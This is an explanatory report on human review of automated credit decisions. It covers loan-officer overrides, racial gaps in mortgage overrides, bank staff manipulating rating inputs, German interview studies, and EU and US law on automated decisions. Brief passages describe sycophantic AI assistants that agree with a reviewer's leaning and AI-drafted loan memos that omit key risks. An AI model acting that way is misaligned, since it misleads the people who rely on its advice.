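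In July 2024, the company began giving equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of their loans defaulted when it evaluated them. According to the 2025 paper, the effect of a shared home province then shrank from −1.6 to −0.4 points, and the benefit of family support rose from 0.4 to 1.3. But the harm from being behind colleagues and the effect of a borrower's other loans both nearly doubled. Chen and colleagues suggest that caring about quality made officers use soft information better but also made the work more demanding. Other things may have changed in the same months, and the study leaves out loans that had not yet matured, so the two halves of the year may not be fully comparable.

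### A discussant's objections

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a set of conference comments on the study, Miao Liu objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's. A larger loan can itself cause a default. Suppose the AI recommends lending 50,000 yuan, which the borrower would repay with a profit of 5,000 for the lender. The officer instead lends 200,000, the borrower defaults, and the lender loses half, or 100,000. The officer's decision has left the lender 105,000 yuan worse off. Under the study's assumption, the AI's loan would also have defaulted and lost 25,000, so the difference is calculated as only 75,000.

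Liu points out that the assumption implies that the AI's recommendations add no information about default risk, although the system's purpose is to provide it. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of default changes with the amount, rate and length of a loan, or using actual outcomes such as days of late payment. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the loans that did not default. The effects of agency problems remained about the same, but those of soft information became less certain.

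The other objection is that the data include no applicant whom an officer turned down. If officers approve mainly when they have heard something favourable, the loans with favourable comments are a selected group, and the benefit of soft information will probably look too large. The harm from agency problems may look too small, because the stricter officers' refusals are missing. Liu asks for a count of the applicants whom the AI approved and an officer refused. A share below 5% would be little cause for concern, but 20% to 30% would call for much more caution.

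### Separating what officers know from how they use data

Miao Liu's earlier paper, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), avoids part of the problem because the lender it studied assigned applicants to officers at random. This was another Chinese small-business lender, and it had no scoring model between 2011 and 2015. Officers saw 70 items of recorded data and some photographs, and could phone the applicant, relatives or colleagues. Nearly all borrowers paid the same interest rate, so after approving an applicant, officers mainly decided how much to lend.

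Liu trained a model to predict repayment and used it to reassign the loans that officers had made among the same borrowers. Within each month, the largest loan went to the borrower with the lowest predicted risk, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. The lender would have lent almost the same total, but its profit would have been at least 38% higher. This is a simulation, since the lender never used the model, but it doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved.

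A borrower might still repay differently if lent a different amount. Because assignment was random, generous and cautious officers handled similar applicants, so Liu could estimate the effect of loan size on repayment by comparing their results.

To measure soft information, Liu trained a separate model for each officer to predict, from the recorded data alone, what loan size the officer would choose. The difference between this prediction and the officer's actual choice reflects whatever else influenced the officer, including calls, photographs and mood. This difference predicted repayment, which it would not have done if it reflected only mood. Loans at the 75th percentile of this difference had a profit rate about 1.5 points higher than those at the 25th.

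The officers were good at learning new things about applicants but poor at combining what was already in the file. They used between 25 and 56 variables, while 147 were useful to the model, counting each category of an item separately. They also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a sharp fall in cash flow, and lent those borrowers too little. But they also gathered more soft information in response to the bad news.

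Liu then trained a model on the loans of the officers who were best at gathering soft information. This model made better decisions than the officers or the first model. The result supports having people collect information and a model weigh it. The Zhejiang lender did nearly the opposite, letting officers make the final decision on how much each fact should count.

### Overrides and race in US mortgages

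US mortgage records allow a more direct test of whether overrides treat groups equally, which profit does not measure. The records include both an automated recommendation and the lender's final decision, for denied applicants as well as approved ones. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019.

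The recommendations came from three systems that government-related mortgage programmes use. These systems are not allowed to consider race or neighbourhood. Lenders don't have to follow the recommendations and often add stricter requirements, known as overlays. An underwriter also checks documents and the property's value, so a denial after a favourable recommendation doesn't necessarily reflect the underwriter's opinion.

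The published denial and disagreement rates are enough to calculate how often lenders overrode the systems in each direction. The two middle rows are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Share of applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 95% | 86% |
| Upward overrides | about 2.5% | about 5.5% |
| Downward overrides | about 5.5% | about 9.5% |
| Lender approves | 92% | 82% |

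The approval-rate ratio fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 and stayed well above 0.8, even though Black applicants were denied at more than twice the rate of White applicants. If lenders had followed every recommendation, the gap in denial rates would have been 8.5 percentage points instead of 9.1.

This small net change does not show that lenders treated similar applicants alike. Upward overrides helped more Black applicants partly because the systems had recommended denying more of them. To compare similar applicants, Bhutta and colleagues first adjusted for the automated recommendation, which reduced the Black–White gap from 9.1 to 4.3 points. Adjusting also for credit score, debt, income, loan size, the lender and other recorded factors left a gap of 2.0 points, equivalent to about 13,500 denials among the 676,000 Black applicants. For Asian and Hispanic applicants, the remaining gaps were 1.4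 and 0.9 points.

Lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants the system had approved and to approve White applicants it had not. A study of Boston mortgages in the early 1990s found a remaining gap of about 8 points, which suggests considerable progress since.

### Bias or missing information?

Even the 2 points may not all be bias, because the records omit things that lenders consider, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues used the automated systems' recommendations to check for such hidden risk. These systems ignore race, so they should recommend denial equally often for Black and White applicants who are alike in every factor the systems use. But among applicants with the same recorded data, the systems recommended denial 1.5 points more often for Black applicants, who must therefore have looked riskier on something outside the researchers' data. For Hispanic and Asian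 applicants, this difference was close to zero, so hidden risk of this kind explains little of their gaps.

A second test compares the 100 largest lenders. If a lender requires six months of savings from everyone, and fewer Black applicants have them, it will deny more Black applicants than White applicants with the same recorded data, even though it treats everyone the same. If such rules cause the gap, it should be larger at lenders that are also strict with White applicants. The gap for Black applicants was in fact 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. The stricter lenders' loans also performed better, which suggests that their rules reflected real risk.

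The test is not conclusive, because bias could produce the same pattern. If every lender denied Black applicants 20% more often than similar White applicants, a lender that denied 5% of White applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that denied 15% would have a gap of 3. Bhutta and colleagues also found a larger gap at online-focused fintech lenders than at others. One would expect a smaller gap there if prejudice in face-to-face meetings were the main cause.

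The 2 points are thus a rough upper limit on unequal treatment in the final decision, as long as the recorded data are fair. That condition matters because staff help applicants assemble their files. Lenders often attributed the remaining denials to incomplete applications or unverified information. In a survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. The researchers found no sign that lenders understated minority applicants' incomes, and no consistent sign that they discouraged minorities from applying. But if staff give some applicants less help with their documents, comparing applicants with equally good files will miss the harm.

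### Changing the data instead of the decision

Staff can also alter a file deliberately. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The bank's model rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cutoff. Officers could not override a rejection or add soft information, but they could change the data they had entered and request a new rating as often as they liked.

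Officers also had a reason to do so. Their bonuses could reach 25% of salary and depended on the volume and terms of new loans, not on whether borrowers repaid.

In one case, an applicant with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 got a rating of 12, one step worse than the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer went back to €10,000 and issued the loan.

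Officers made repeated attempts most often for applicants who first scored just beyond the cutoff. Until the end of 2008, when the cutoff was 14, they requested an average of 2.1 ratings for applicants who first scored 14 and 3.2 for those who first scored 15. In January 2009, the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 1.9 ratings for applicants who first scored 11 and 2.8 for those who first scored 12.

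Some of these changes could have been honest corrections, or efforts to help customers the officer knew to be reliable. Berg and colleagues tested this by comparing loans with the same final rating, so they did not need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If officers had mostly been improving the data, borrowers who passed after many attempts should have defaulted no more often than others with the same rating. Under the stricter cutoff, 10.1% of borrowers with a final rating of 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% after one or two. Under the old cutoff, the figures for a rating of 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. Away from the cutoff, the number of attempts made no clear difference. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed each other quickly and when officers had lowered the applicant's recorded debts or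 expenses, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, found that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. The researchers could see the earlier attempts because a rarely used risk-management system had stored them, which most officers didn't know. The official files would have shown that every loan met the cutoff and that the override rate was zero. A cap on overrides would not have restrained these officers either, because they never overrode the model. Such a cap can guarantee a limit on how far people change a model's results only if they cannot also change the data the model uses.

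## Interviews with loan staff and studies of how banks organise review

Loan records show what staff did but rarely why. Interviews and workplace studies can reveal their reasons, routines and constraints. In Germany, such research shows that bank staff's influence over lending decisions varies widely. Some risk analysts can disregard a rating, while loan consultants at one large bank have to explain decisions they cannot change.

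### How researchers mapped German lending

Züger and colleagues studied what gives a person real influence over an automated lending decision. They used published sources to draw a diagram of the people and computer systems involved in consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They corrected it after a roundtable that included bank staff, credit bureaus and consumer advocates, and again after the interviews. Nine of the 19 people they interviewed worked outside lenders, for example in debt counselling, at Schufa or at BaFin.

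The researchers found several people acting at different points, though they had expected one person checking one recommendation. According to HIIG, nobody had a complete overview of the process.

One adviser recalled thinking that the bank could not give a couple on parental leave a mortgage, until a colleague suggested processing the application by hand. The bank therefore had a way around its automated system, but the adviser hadn't thought of using it. The story doesn't show whether the couple repaid, or how many similar customers went away because their adviser never asked a colleague. Staff may also be more likely to remember exceptions that turned out well. To find out whether such exceptions improve lending, the bank would have to compare repayment rates on these loans and others.

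### What gives a reviewer influence

Züger and colleagues identified seven factors that affect staff directly and seven that concern the technology. Two of the staff factors are personal contact with applicants, which only front-desk advisers have, and wide freedom to decide, which only risk analysts have. The advisers are therefore the most likely to learn something the model lacks, but they can't act on it alone.

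The yellow light solves only part of this problem. Züger and colleagues recommend that other automated systems refer uncertain cases to people too, but a system can be wrong about cases it rates as clear. The man with the severance payment would have received a clear rejection rather than a yellow light. His loan depended on an adviser noticing the mistake and persuading someone to make an exception.

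Online applications make such mistakes harder to notice. One banking expert said the forms have no free-text field, so applicants can't describe circumstances the forms don't cover. Without an adviser, applicants must also enter everything correctly themselves, often without knowing which details matter.

Reviewers need to understand the system as well. An analyst who believes a set of fixed rules is a learning system may assume it has already taken unusual circumstances into account. HIIG recommends regular training in how the system works and its limits, particularly for risk analysts. The interviews support this recommendation by documenting the confusion, but they can't show how much training would improve analysts' decisions.

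Züger and colleagues suggest that loan staff may be more cautious if their bonus or promotion depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much they lend. The interviews don't measure this effect, but it is consistent with the loan records of the European bank whose officers altered applicants' data, since those officers earned bonuses for lending more.

The way a bank treats mistakes also affects how staff review loans. If a borrower defaults, an analyst who followed the recommendation can point to the rating, while one who overrode a recommended denial may get the blame. Staff who fear serious consequences may therefore study a file for longer but be less willing to override the recommendation, even when they have the authority to do so.

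Time is not among the 14 factors. Züger and colleagues mention workload, stress and fatigue only when discussing earlier research, perhaps because the analysts at these banks were not short of time. An analyst who decides two cases in an eight-hour day has up to four hours for each. With 60 cases, the analyst would have eight minutes for each, which might be enough to read a summary but not to check a borrower's accounts. A bank could increase caseloads in this way without changing anyone's formal authority.

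Giving staff more freedom doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. A financial researcher told the interviewers that a bank representative had said an employee's bad gut feeling could be enough to refuse a consumer loan, even if everything else looked good. This account is second-hand, but it describes a downward override that nobody could check, because an employee who relies on a gut feeling gives no reasons that a reviewer could examine.

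### Consultants who explain but cannot decide

At some banks, the employee who meets the customer has no say in the loan decision. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler studied loan consultants who had managed the whole process, including the decision and the loan amount, until their bank introduced an AI system. The researchers interviewed 60 consultants in 2019, according to idw, a German science news service. Under the new system, the consultants entered the customer's data, received the decision and had to justify it to the customer. They could not influence, adapt or overrule it.

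The later study *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes the same kind of work at a large German bank. Mayer observed consultants and held 70 interviews and informal conversations with consultants and customers between 2019 and 2025. Her fieldwork for both studies began in January 2019, so the two may overlap and should not count as independent findings.

To explain a rejection, the consultants had a one-page list of rules that approximated the AI's reasons. Such a list can mislead if, for example, the AI rejects an applicant because of a combination of short employment and high rent, but the list gives only low income as the reason. The consultant may then advise the applicant to reapply with a higher income, which might not change the result.

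Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with a plant-breeding company and a recruitment department where experts also had to present an AI's decisions. Across the three workplaces, clients accepted decisions more readily when the experts learned what the clients needed and adapted their explanations. Adapting explanations helps the experts keep their standing but doesn't improve the decisions. A consultant who is good at explaining could also talk a customer out of challenging a mistaken loan denial.

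The consultants are in a very different position from the analysts in Züger and colleagues' study, although both groups work at German banks. HIIG's project page *Human in the Loop* distinguishes between people who can fully review an automated decision, people who can only make changes and people who must follow preset criteria. The consultants fit none of these groups. A diagram of their bank's process would still show a person between the AI and the customer, so a lender or regulator has to ask what happens when that person disagrees with the AI. Courts have also considered what counts as human review.

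### What staff wanted from a fairness tool

Some of the researchers who ran the experiments in which the public adjusted a loan model also worked with bank staff. For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), a study led by the technology company Fujitsu, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from a bank in Italy. Each group met separately for two sessions of two hours. The participants examined 1,000 real loan decisions and discussed designs for software that would help them look for unfairness.

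The loan officers mostly judged fairness one application at a time, and they cared most about whether the applicant could afford the loan. One compared borrowing for a car with borrowing for healthcare and asked, "Why should I receive a different result if I can afford something?" The data scientists preferred to compare groups, which they considered more objective. One asked how anyone could determine that two people are similar.

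Their jobs help explain the difference. The officers saw the model as support for a person's decision about a particular customer. The data scientists expected people to check the model before the bank adopted it, so they wanted figures about all of its decisions.

Loan officers and data scientists can both be right about the same rule. Suppose a bank approves anyone who would have at least €300 left each month after expenses and the loan instalment. An applicant with an income of €2,000, expenses of €1,300 and an instalment of €350 passes, whatever their nationality. An officer would see that the rule treats everyone alike, but if 80% of citizens and 60% of foreigners pass, the approval-rate ratio is 0.75, and a data scientist would find that the model fails the usual test.

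An officer would have trouble noticing this gap in daily work. If ten foreigners apply in a month, the officer will refuse four on average, compared with two out of ten citizens. But even at the citizens' approval rate of 80%, four or more refusals out of ten would occur by chance about one month in eight. To detect the gap, someone has to add up the results of many officers.

The officers did care about groups, and some mentioned that young people and foreigners were at a disadvantage. But they interpreted the figures differently. One considered the higher rejection rate for foreigners a notable gap, while another found nothing unusual in it because citizens usually earn more. Experience in lending can suggest why a gap exists, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is acceptable.

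The officers wanted to stay involved mainly because of soft information. One had spent two years at a branch in a very small town and called knowledge of the customer "very valuable". This officer wanted to help the system reach the right decision by adding such knowledge, not to overrule it. Information added this way would also be easier to check later, if the bank recorded it.

Nakao and colleagues then built a prototype and tested it in one-hour sessions with eight loan officers and nine data scientists. The prototype included a diagram of how items of data affect one another and the decision, a list of all applications and a chart for comparing similar ones. All nine data scientists and six of the eight officers said they would compare applications this way, so the data scientists were more interested in single cases than the workshops had suggested. Four officers and seven data scientists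 wanted to create their own measures, and the officers mainly wanted one for affordability.

Officers still found some of the basic terms difficult. Five of the eight had trouble with "target", the outcome a model predicts. Four misunderstood "sensitive features", the items users mark because they could lead to discrimination. Officers often took either term to mean any item that mattered to the decision. An officer who marks income as sensitive for this reason would have the tool compare rich and poor applicants, and might overlook differences between men and women.

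One officer said the diagram confirmed their belief that age mattered more than gender or citizenship. But the researchers intended lending experts to check such diagrams, because an algorithm infers the links from data. Nobody has tested the diagram independently if the officer trusts it because it matches their experience and the bank then relies on the officer's approval.

Participants rated the prototype as useful, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped anyone find unfair decisions. They involved only one bank and did not test the prototype in everyday work.

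### Who reviews the model as a whole

US lenders assign much of this work to specialists. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators about how lenders test their models for discrimination. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team. However, the researchers looked for people with experience of such testing, so lenders that neglected it were unlikely to be included.

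Lenders usually begin by rating how much risk a model poses to consumers. A model that approves loans gets a closer review than one with little effect on customers. Reviewers then check whether each item of data the model uses has an understandable connection to creditworthiness and whether it closely tracks a protected characteristic. Many lenders keep a red list of items a model may not use, a yellow list of items that need further analysis and a green list of items with a clear, defensible connection to credit.

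People without training in machine learning can help with some of this. A loan officer may know why a particular item of data predicts repayment, or why it doesn't. But a list of approved items can't replace a test of the model's results, because approved items can still reflect differences between groups. The models that pose the most risk also go through such a test.

In their interviews, Black and colleagues found that regulators' examinations were the main reason for the reviewers' work, and that its effect often depended on how well the teams handled competing business interests. A specialist who finds a fairer but less profitable model may need the prospect of an examination to persuade managers to adopt it. Methods varied widely between lenders, so knowing that a lender has a team is little help in judging how thorough it is.

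### When the model is usually right

In 2026, trade publications reported that banks were worried about staff not paying attention. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes a fear of "automation complacency", in which bored workers miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a reviewer reads the files. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who agrees with all 1,000 without reading a file is right 98% of the time. A careful reviewer who corrects half of the errors and makes no new ones is right 99% of the time. A manager who looks only at these percentages might not notice the difference. At one or two files a day, a reviewer would see a wrong recommendation only about once every five to ten weeks.

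The professionals in the European Commission's experiment had the opposite problem, but they used the model for only 12 choices. Complacency is more likely among people who have seen a model succeed for months.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by consulting an AI assistant. *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) describes research showing that AI programs can reinforce bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought. A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with its user, so a reviewer inclined to refuse a loan who asks whether that is sensible may receive a list of reasons to refuse, and become more confident without learning anything new.

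Making work slightly harder on purpose may keep staff from relying too much on AI. Martin (2026), in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI*, reports that research by MIT and the Australian bank CommBank found this "beneficial friction" helpful. Because CommBank took part in research on a practice that banks might adopt, the result is worth testing independently but is not strong evidence about lending decisions.

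### When AI also writes the loan memo

The people who decide on a loan read a memo that summarises the borrower's finances, the loan's purpose and its risks. Analysts traditionally wrote these memos. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now let AI score borrowers and draft the memos, often without updating their own rules.

Having a system write loan memos can remove a check that banks used to get when analysts wrote them. Suppose the system misreads the borrower's accounts in 10 of 1,000 files. An analyst who writes each memo from the original accounts might notice 8 of these errors. If the system writes the memos from the figures it has misread, all 10 errors will appear in both the score and the memo. A reviewer who reads only the score and the memo will find that they agree, but this is no evidence that either is correct, because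 both rely on the same figures.

A draft can also mislead without stating anything false. It may leave out the loss of a major customer, so the reviewer may not know to ask about it. It may also hide a conflict between the recommendation and its reasons, which was the sign that helped evaluators most in the microloan trial. Using a different AI model for the memo would help only partly if both models worked from the same misread figures.

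Drafting by AI saves time that a reviewer could spend on the original documents. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* describes a similar division of labour for estimating losses on existing loans, where AI updates information and bankers still make the judgments. But a lender may instead use the saved time to give each reviewer more files. American Banker's *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI-generated 'workslop'* warns that generative AI can produce poor work faster than people can review it.

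Outdated rules make the problem worse. A bank might require a senior employee to read the memo before approving a large loan. When an analyst wrote the memo, the rule meant that two people had considered the borrower and at least one had studied the accounts. If AI writes the memo, the bank can follow the same rule without anyone opening the accounts.

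## What the law requires of human review, and what cases have shown

A bank whose reviewers never open the accounts may have a legal problem as well as a practical one. In the EU, a lender needs a specific legal ground to let a computer alone refuse a loan, and having an employee merely confirm the result doesn't remove that need. US law forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but it gives applicants no general right to a human reviewer.

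### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Applicants can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

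Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a lender's refusals still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on each one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not Schufa, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

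In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include a calculated repayment probability. Schufa produced that probability automatically. The probability also affected applicants significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

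A narrower reading of "decision", covering only what the bank did, would have left applicants without an explanation. Schufa would not have had to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have had to explain it, but generally doesn't know how the score is calculated.

Under the ruling, a nominal reviewer at the bank makes little difference. The Court looked for automation at the credit bureau, where no person was involved, so the bank's employee matters only to how strongly the bank draws on the score. Suppose 1,000 applicants have an insufficient score. A bank that refuses 990 of them clearly draws strongly on it, while one that reads the files and refuses 500 has a good argument that it does not. The Court set no threshold. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do, so evidence that banks act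 differently could change the result.

However, agreement with the score is an imperfect sign that a review is in name only. If the score is accurate, a careful reviewer will also refuse nearly everyone it ranks low. A lender that wanted its reviews to look independent could encourage staff to override the score more often, which can easily add more errors than it removes. Records of what the reviewer examined and why they agreed would be better evidence.

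At the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, the red light probably counts as an automated decision even when the applicant is sitting opposite an adviser, because the adviser can't change it. The risk analysts who handle yellow cases have more authority, since they can disregard the rating.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but a score that lenders rely on strongly needs one of the three exceptions. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law provides such an exception. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how scores are used but not how they are produced.

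The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, avoids the argument about "solely". Consumers can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review. A lender can't refuse on the ground that an employee took part in the original decision.

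### Explaining a refusal

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the lender reached it. The CJEU addressed this in 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns what "meaningful information about the logic involved" such a customer can demand. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

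datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a passage that entitles the customer to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Giving them a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the score would have passed with monthly debts of €300 instead of €450.

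The loan consultants explained an AI's refusals from a one-page list of approximate rules, so the reasons they gave may not describe the procedure that the bank "actually applied" to the customer.

Companies often reply that the details are trade secrets. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a company must then disclose the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the customer may see. Schufa settled the matter with OQ by claiming secrecy, which a company can no longer do.

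German authorities have fined two companies over failures of this kind. In May 2023, the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000. The bank's algorithm had rejected a customer's online application for a credit card, although he had a good Schufa credit score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring and would not say what had counted against him. The commissioner found that this prevented him from meaningfully contesting the decision.

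In September 2025, the Hamburg commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately answering customers who asked why their credit card applications had been refused. The company's automated system had rejected several applicants despite their good credit ratings. Both authorities imposed fines for the missing explanations, so the lenders could have avoided them by explaining the refusals properly, without changing any decisions.

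### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act adds duties concerning the system and the people who oversee it. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud. This entry does not cover ratings of companies. The Act probably does not cover simple if-then rules, such as those German bank staff described, because its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

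The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and supply it in a way that enables the overseers to do five things. The lending examples in the table are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | Example at a lender |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the training data included few self-employed people, and notices when their refusals suddenly double |
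| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a green light can make a doubtful payslip look convincing |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows what share of borrowers with a given score actually defaulted |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can approve an applicant with a red light |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Can halt automatic refusals and send the files to analysts |

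The lender is the "deployer". Its main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system and keep the system's logs. A bank that builds its own model also has the developer's duties. The loan consultants who could not overrule their bank's AI would not qualify as its overseers, so the bank would have to assign someone else.

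Neither article requires a person to review every loan. The overseers' abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the Act's requirement that two people confirm a result applies to certain biometric systems, not to credit. A lender might comply by having a small team monitor an otherwise automatic process. Such monitoring could detect differences between groups better than file-by-file review, because a gap in approval rates is visible only in the totals.

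The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still follow bad advice. In the Commission's own experiment, professionals treated a fair and a discriminatory model alike even after being told which one they had. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers, although the design and context of the work also contribute to the bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the lender decides how many files each reviewer gets and whether an override can cost someone a bonus.

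These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

The amendments also clarify that the rules will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore put a scoring model into service in November 2027 and keep using it outside the rules for years. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the effect of this exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those for government loan programmes, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

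A separate duty to train staff is now weaker. Companies must "take measures to support" their employees' understanding of AI, but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level of it. The stricter requirement for people assigned to oversee high-risk systems remains, but does not take effect until December 2027, along with the other duties.

Another amendment could make oversight easier to check. In exceptional cases, lenders may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Using this data could reduce the need to guess applicants' groups from surnames and postcodes. However, the amendment does not require lenders to look for bias, and it is unclear whether they could use such data to maintain a permanent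 cap on overrides for each group.

### When human discretion was part of the problem

The case of Earnest, a US student lender, shows that regulators may object to what people do with a model as well as to the model itself. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations set out in the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, and no court ruled on them.

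Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy allowed exceptions only with the approval of a senior credit officer or a committee. According to the state, underwriters in practice could override both recommendations until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice for recording them.

The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them against each other. They could give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score called for a higher rate. A single adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold. The state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and that internal messages showed underwriters unsure what to decide and discussing individual colleagues'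 biases.

Removing the underwriters would not have solved the problem, because people had also shaped the models. People at Earnest chose the variables and weights for the model that assessed applications to refinance student loans. Until September 2017, one of these variables was the average default rate at the applicant's university. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate the earlier decisions. A model built this way can keep favouring certain careers or universities after the people who favoured them have left.

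Employees also had to explain refusals they didn't understand. When they rejected an applicant manually, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, so employees picked another reason. An applicant whose university had lowered the score might have been told that income was the problem, and tried to earn more. Later, when an automatic system failed to produce a specific reason, Earnest sent the file to an employee, who didn't know why the model had rejected the application.

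The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. A policy required written certification that each new lending criterion was fair, but the compliance officer never received any certifications.

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents the settlement with Earnest as a warning to other lenders. Its terms require Earnest to test human judgment much as it would test a model. Earnest must train its underwriters in fair-lending law, assess their decisions every year, control overrides so that they don't discriminate, and document each judgmental decision for at least four years. It must also keep the model's prediction, how staff used it, the final decision and, for loans it makes, the repayment history.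 These records let Earnest compare overrides with the model's recommendations, which it could not reliably do when nobody recorded exceptions. The settlement doesn't limit the number of overrides or the gap between groups.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The main federal law in the Earnest case was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Act and Regulation B, which sets out the details, apply whether a person or a model decides. A lender that refuses an application must give specific and accurate reasons, but it doesn't have to offer a human review. An American applicant may be told that an application was refused because of "length of employment", and nobody at the lender has to consider a reply.

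The Massachusetts case relied heavily on disparate impact, the idea that unequal results can break the law even without any intention to discriminate. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation. Under the proposal, lenders still could not treat applicants differently because of race or deliberately use a neutral-looking criterion as a substitute for race, but a gap in approval rates would no longer be enough on its own to establish a violation. The proposal left the duty to give reasons in place.

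Such a change reduces the federal pressure to test models, which Black and colleagues' interviewees described as the main reason for their work. States can still act under their own laws. Massachusetts, for instance, alleged that using the university default rate violated the federal act and was also an unfair practice under state consumer law.

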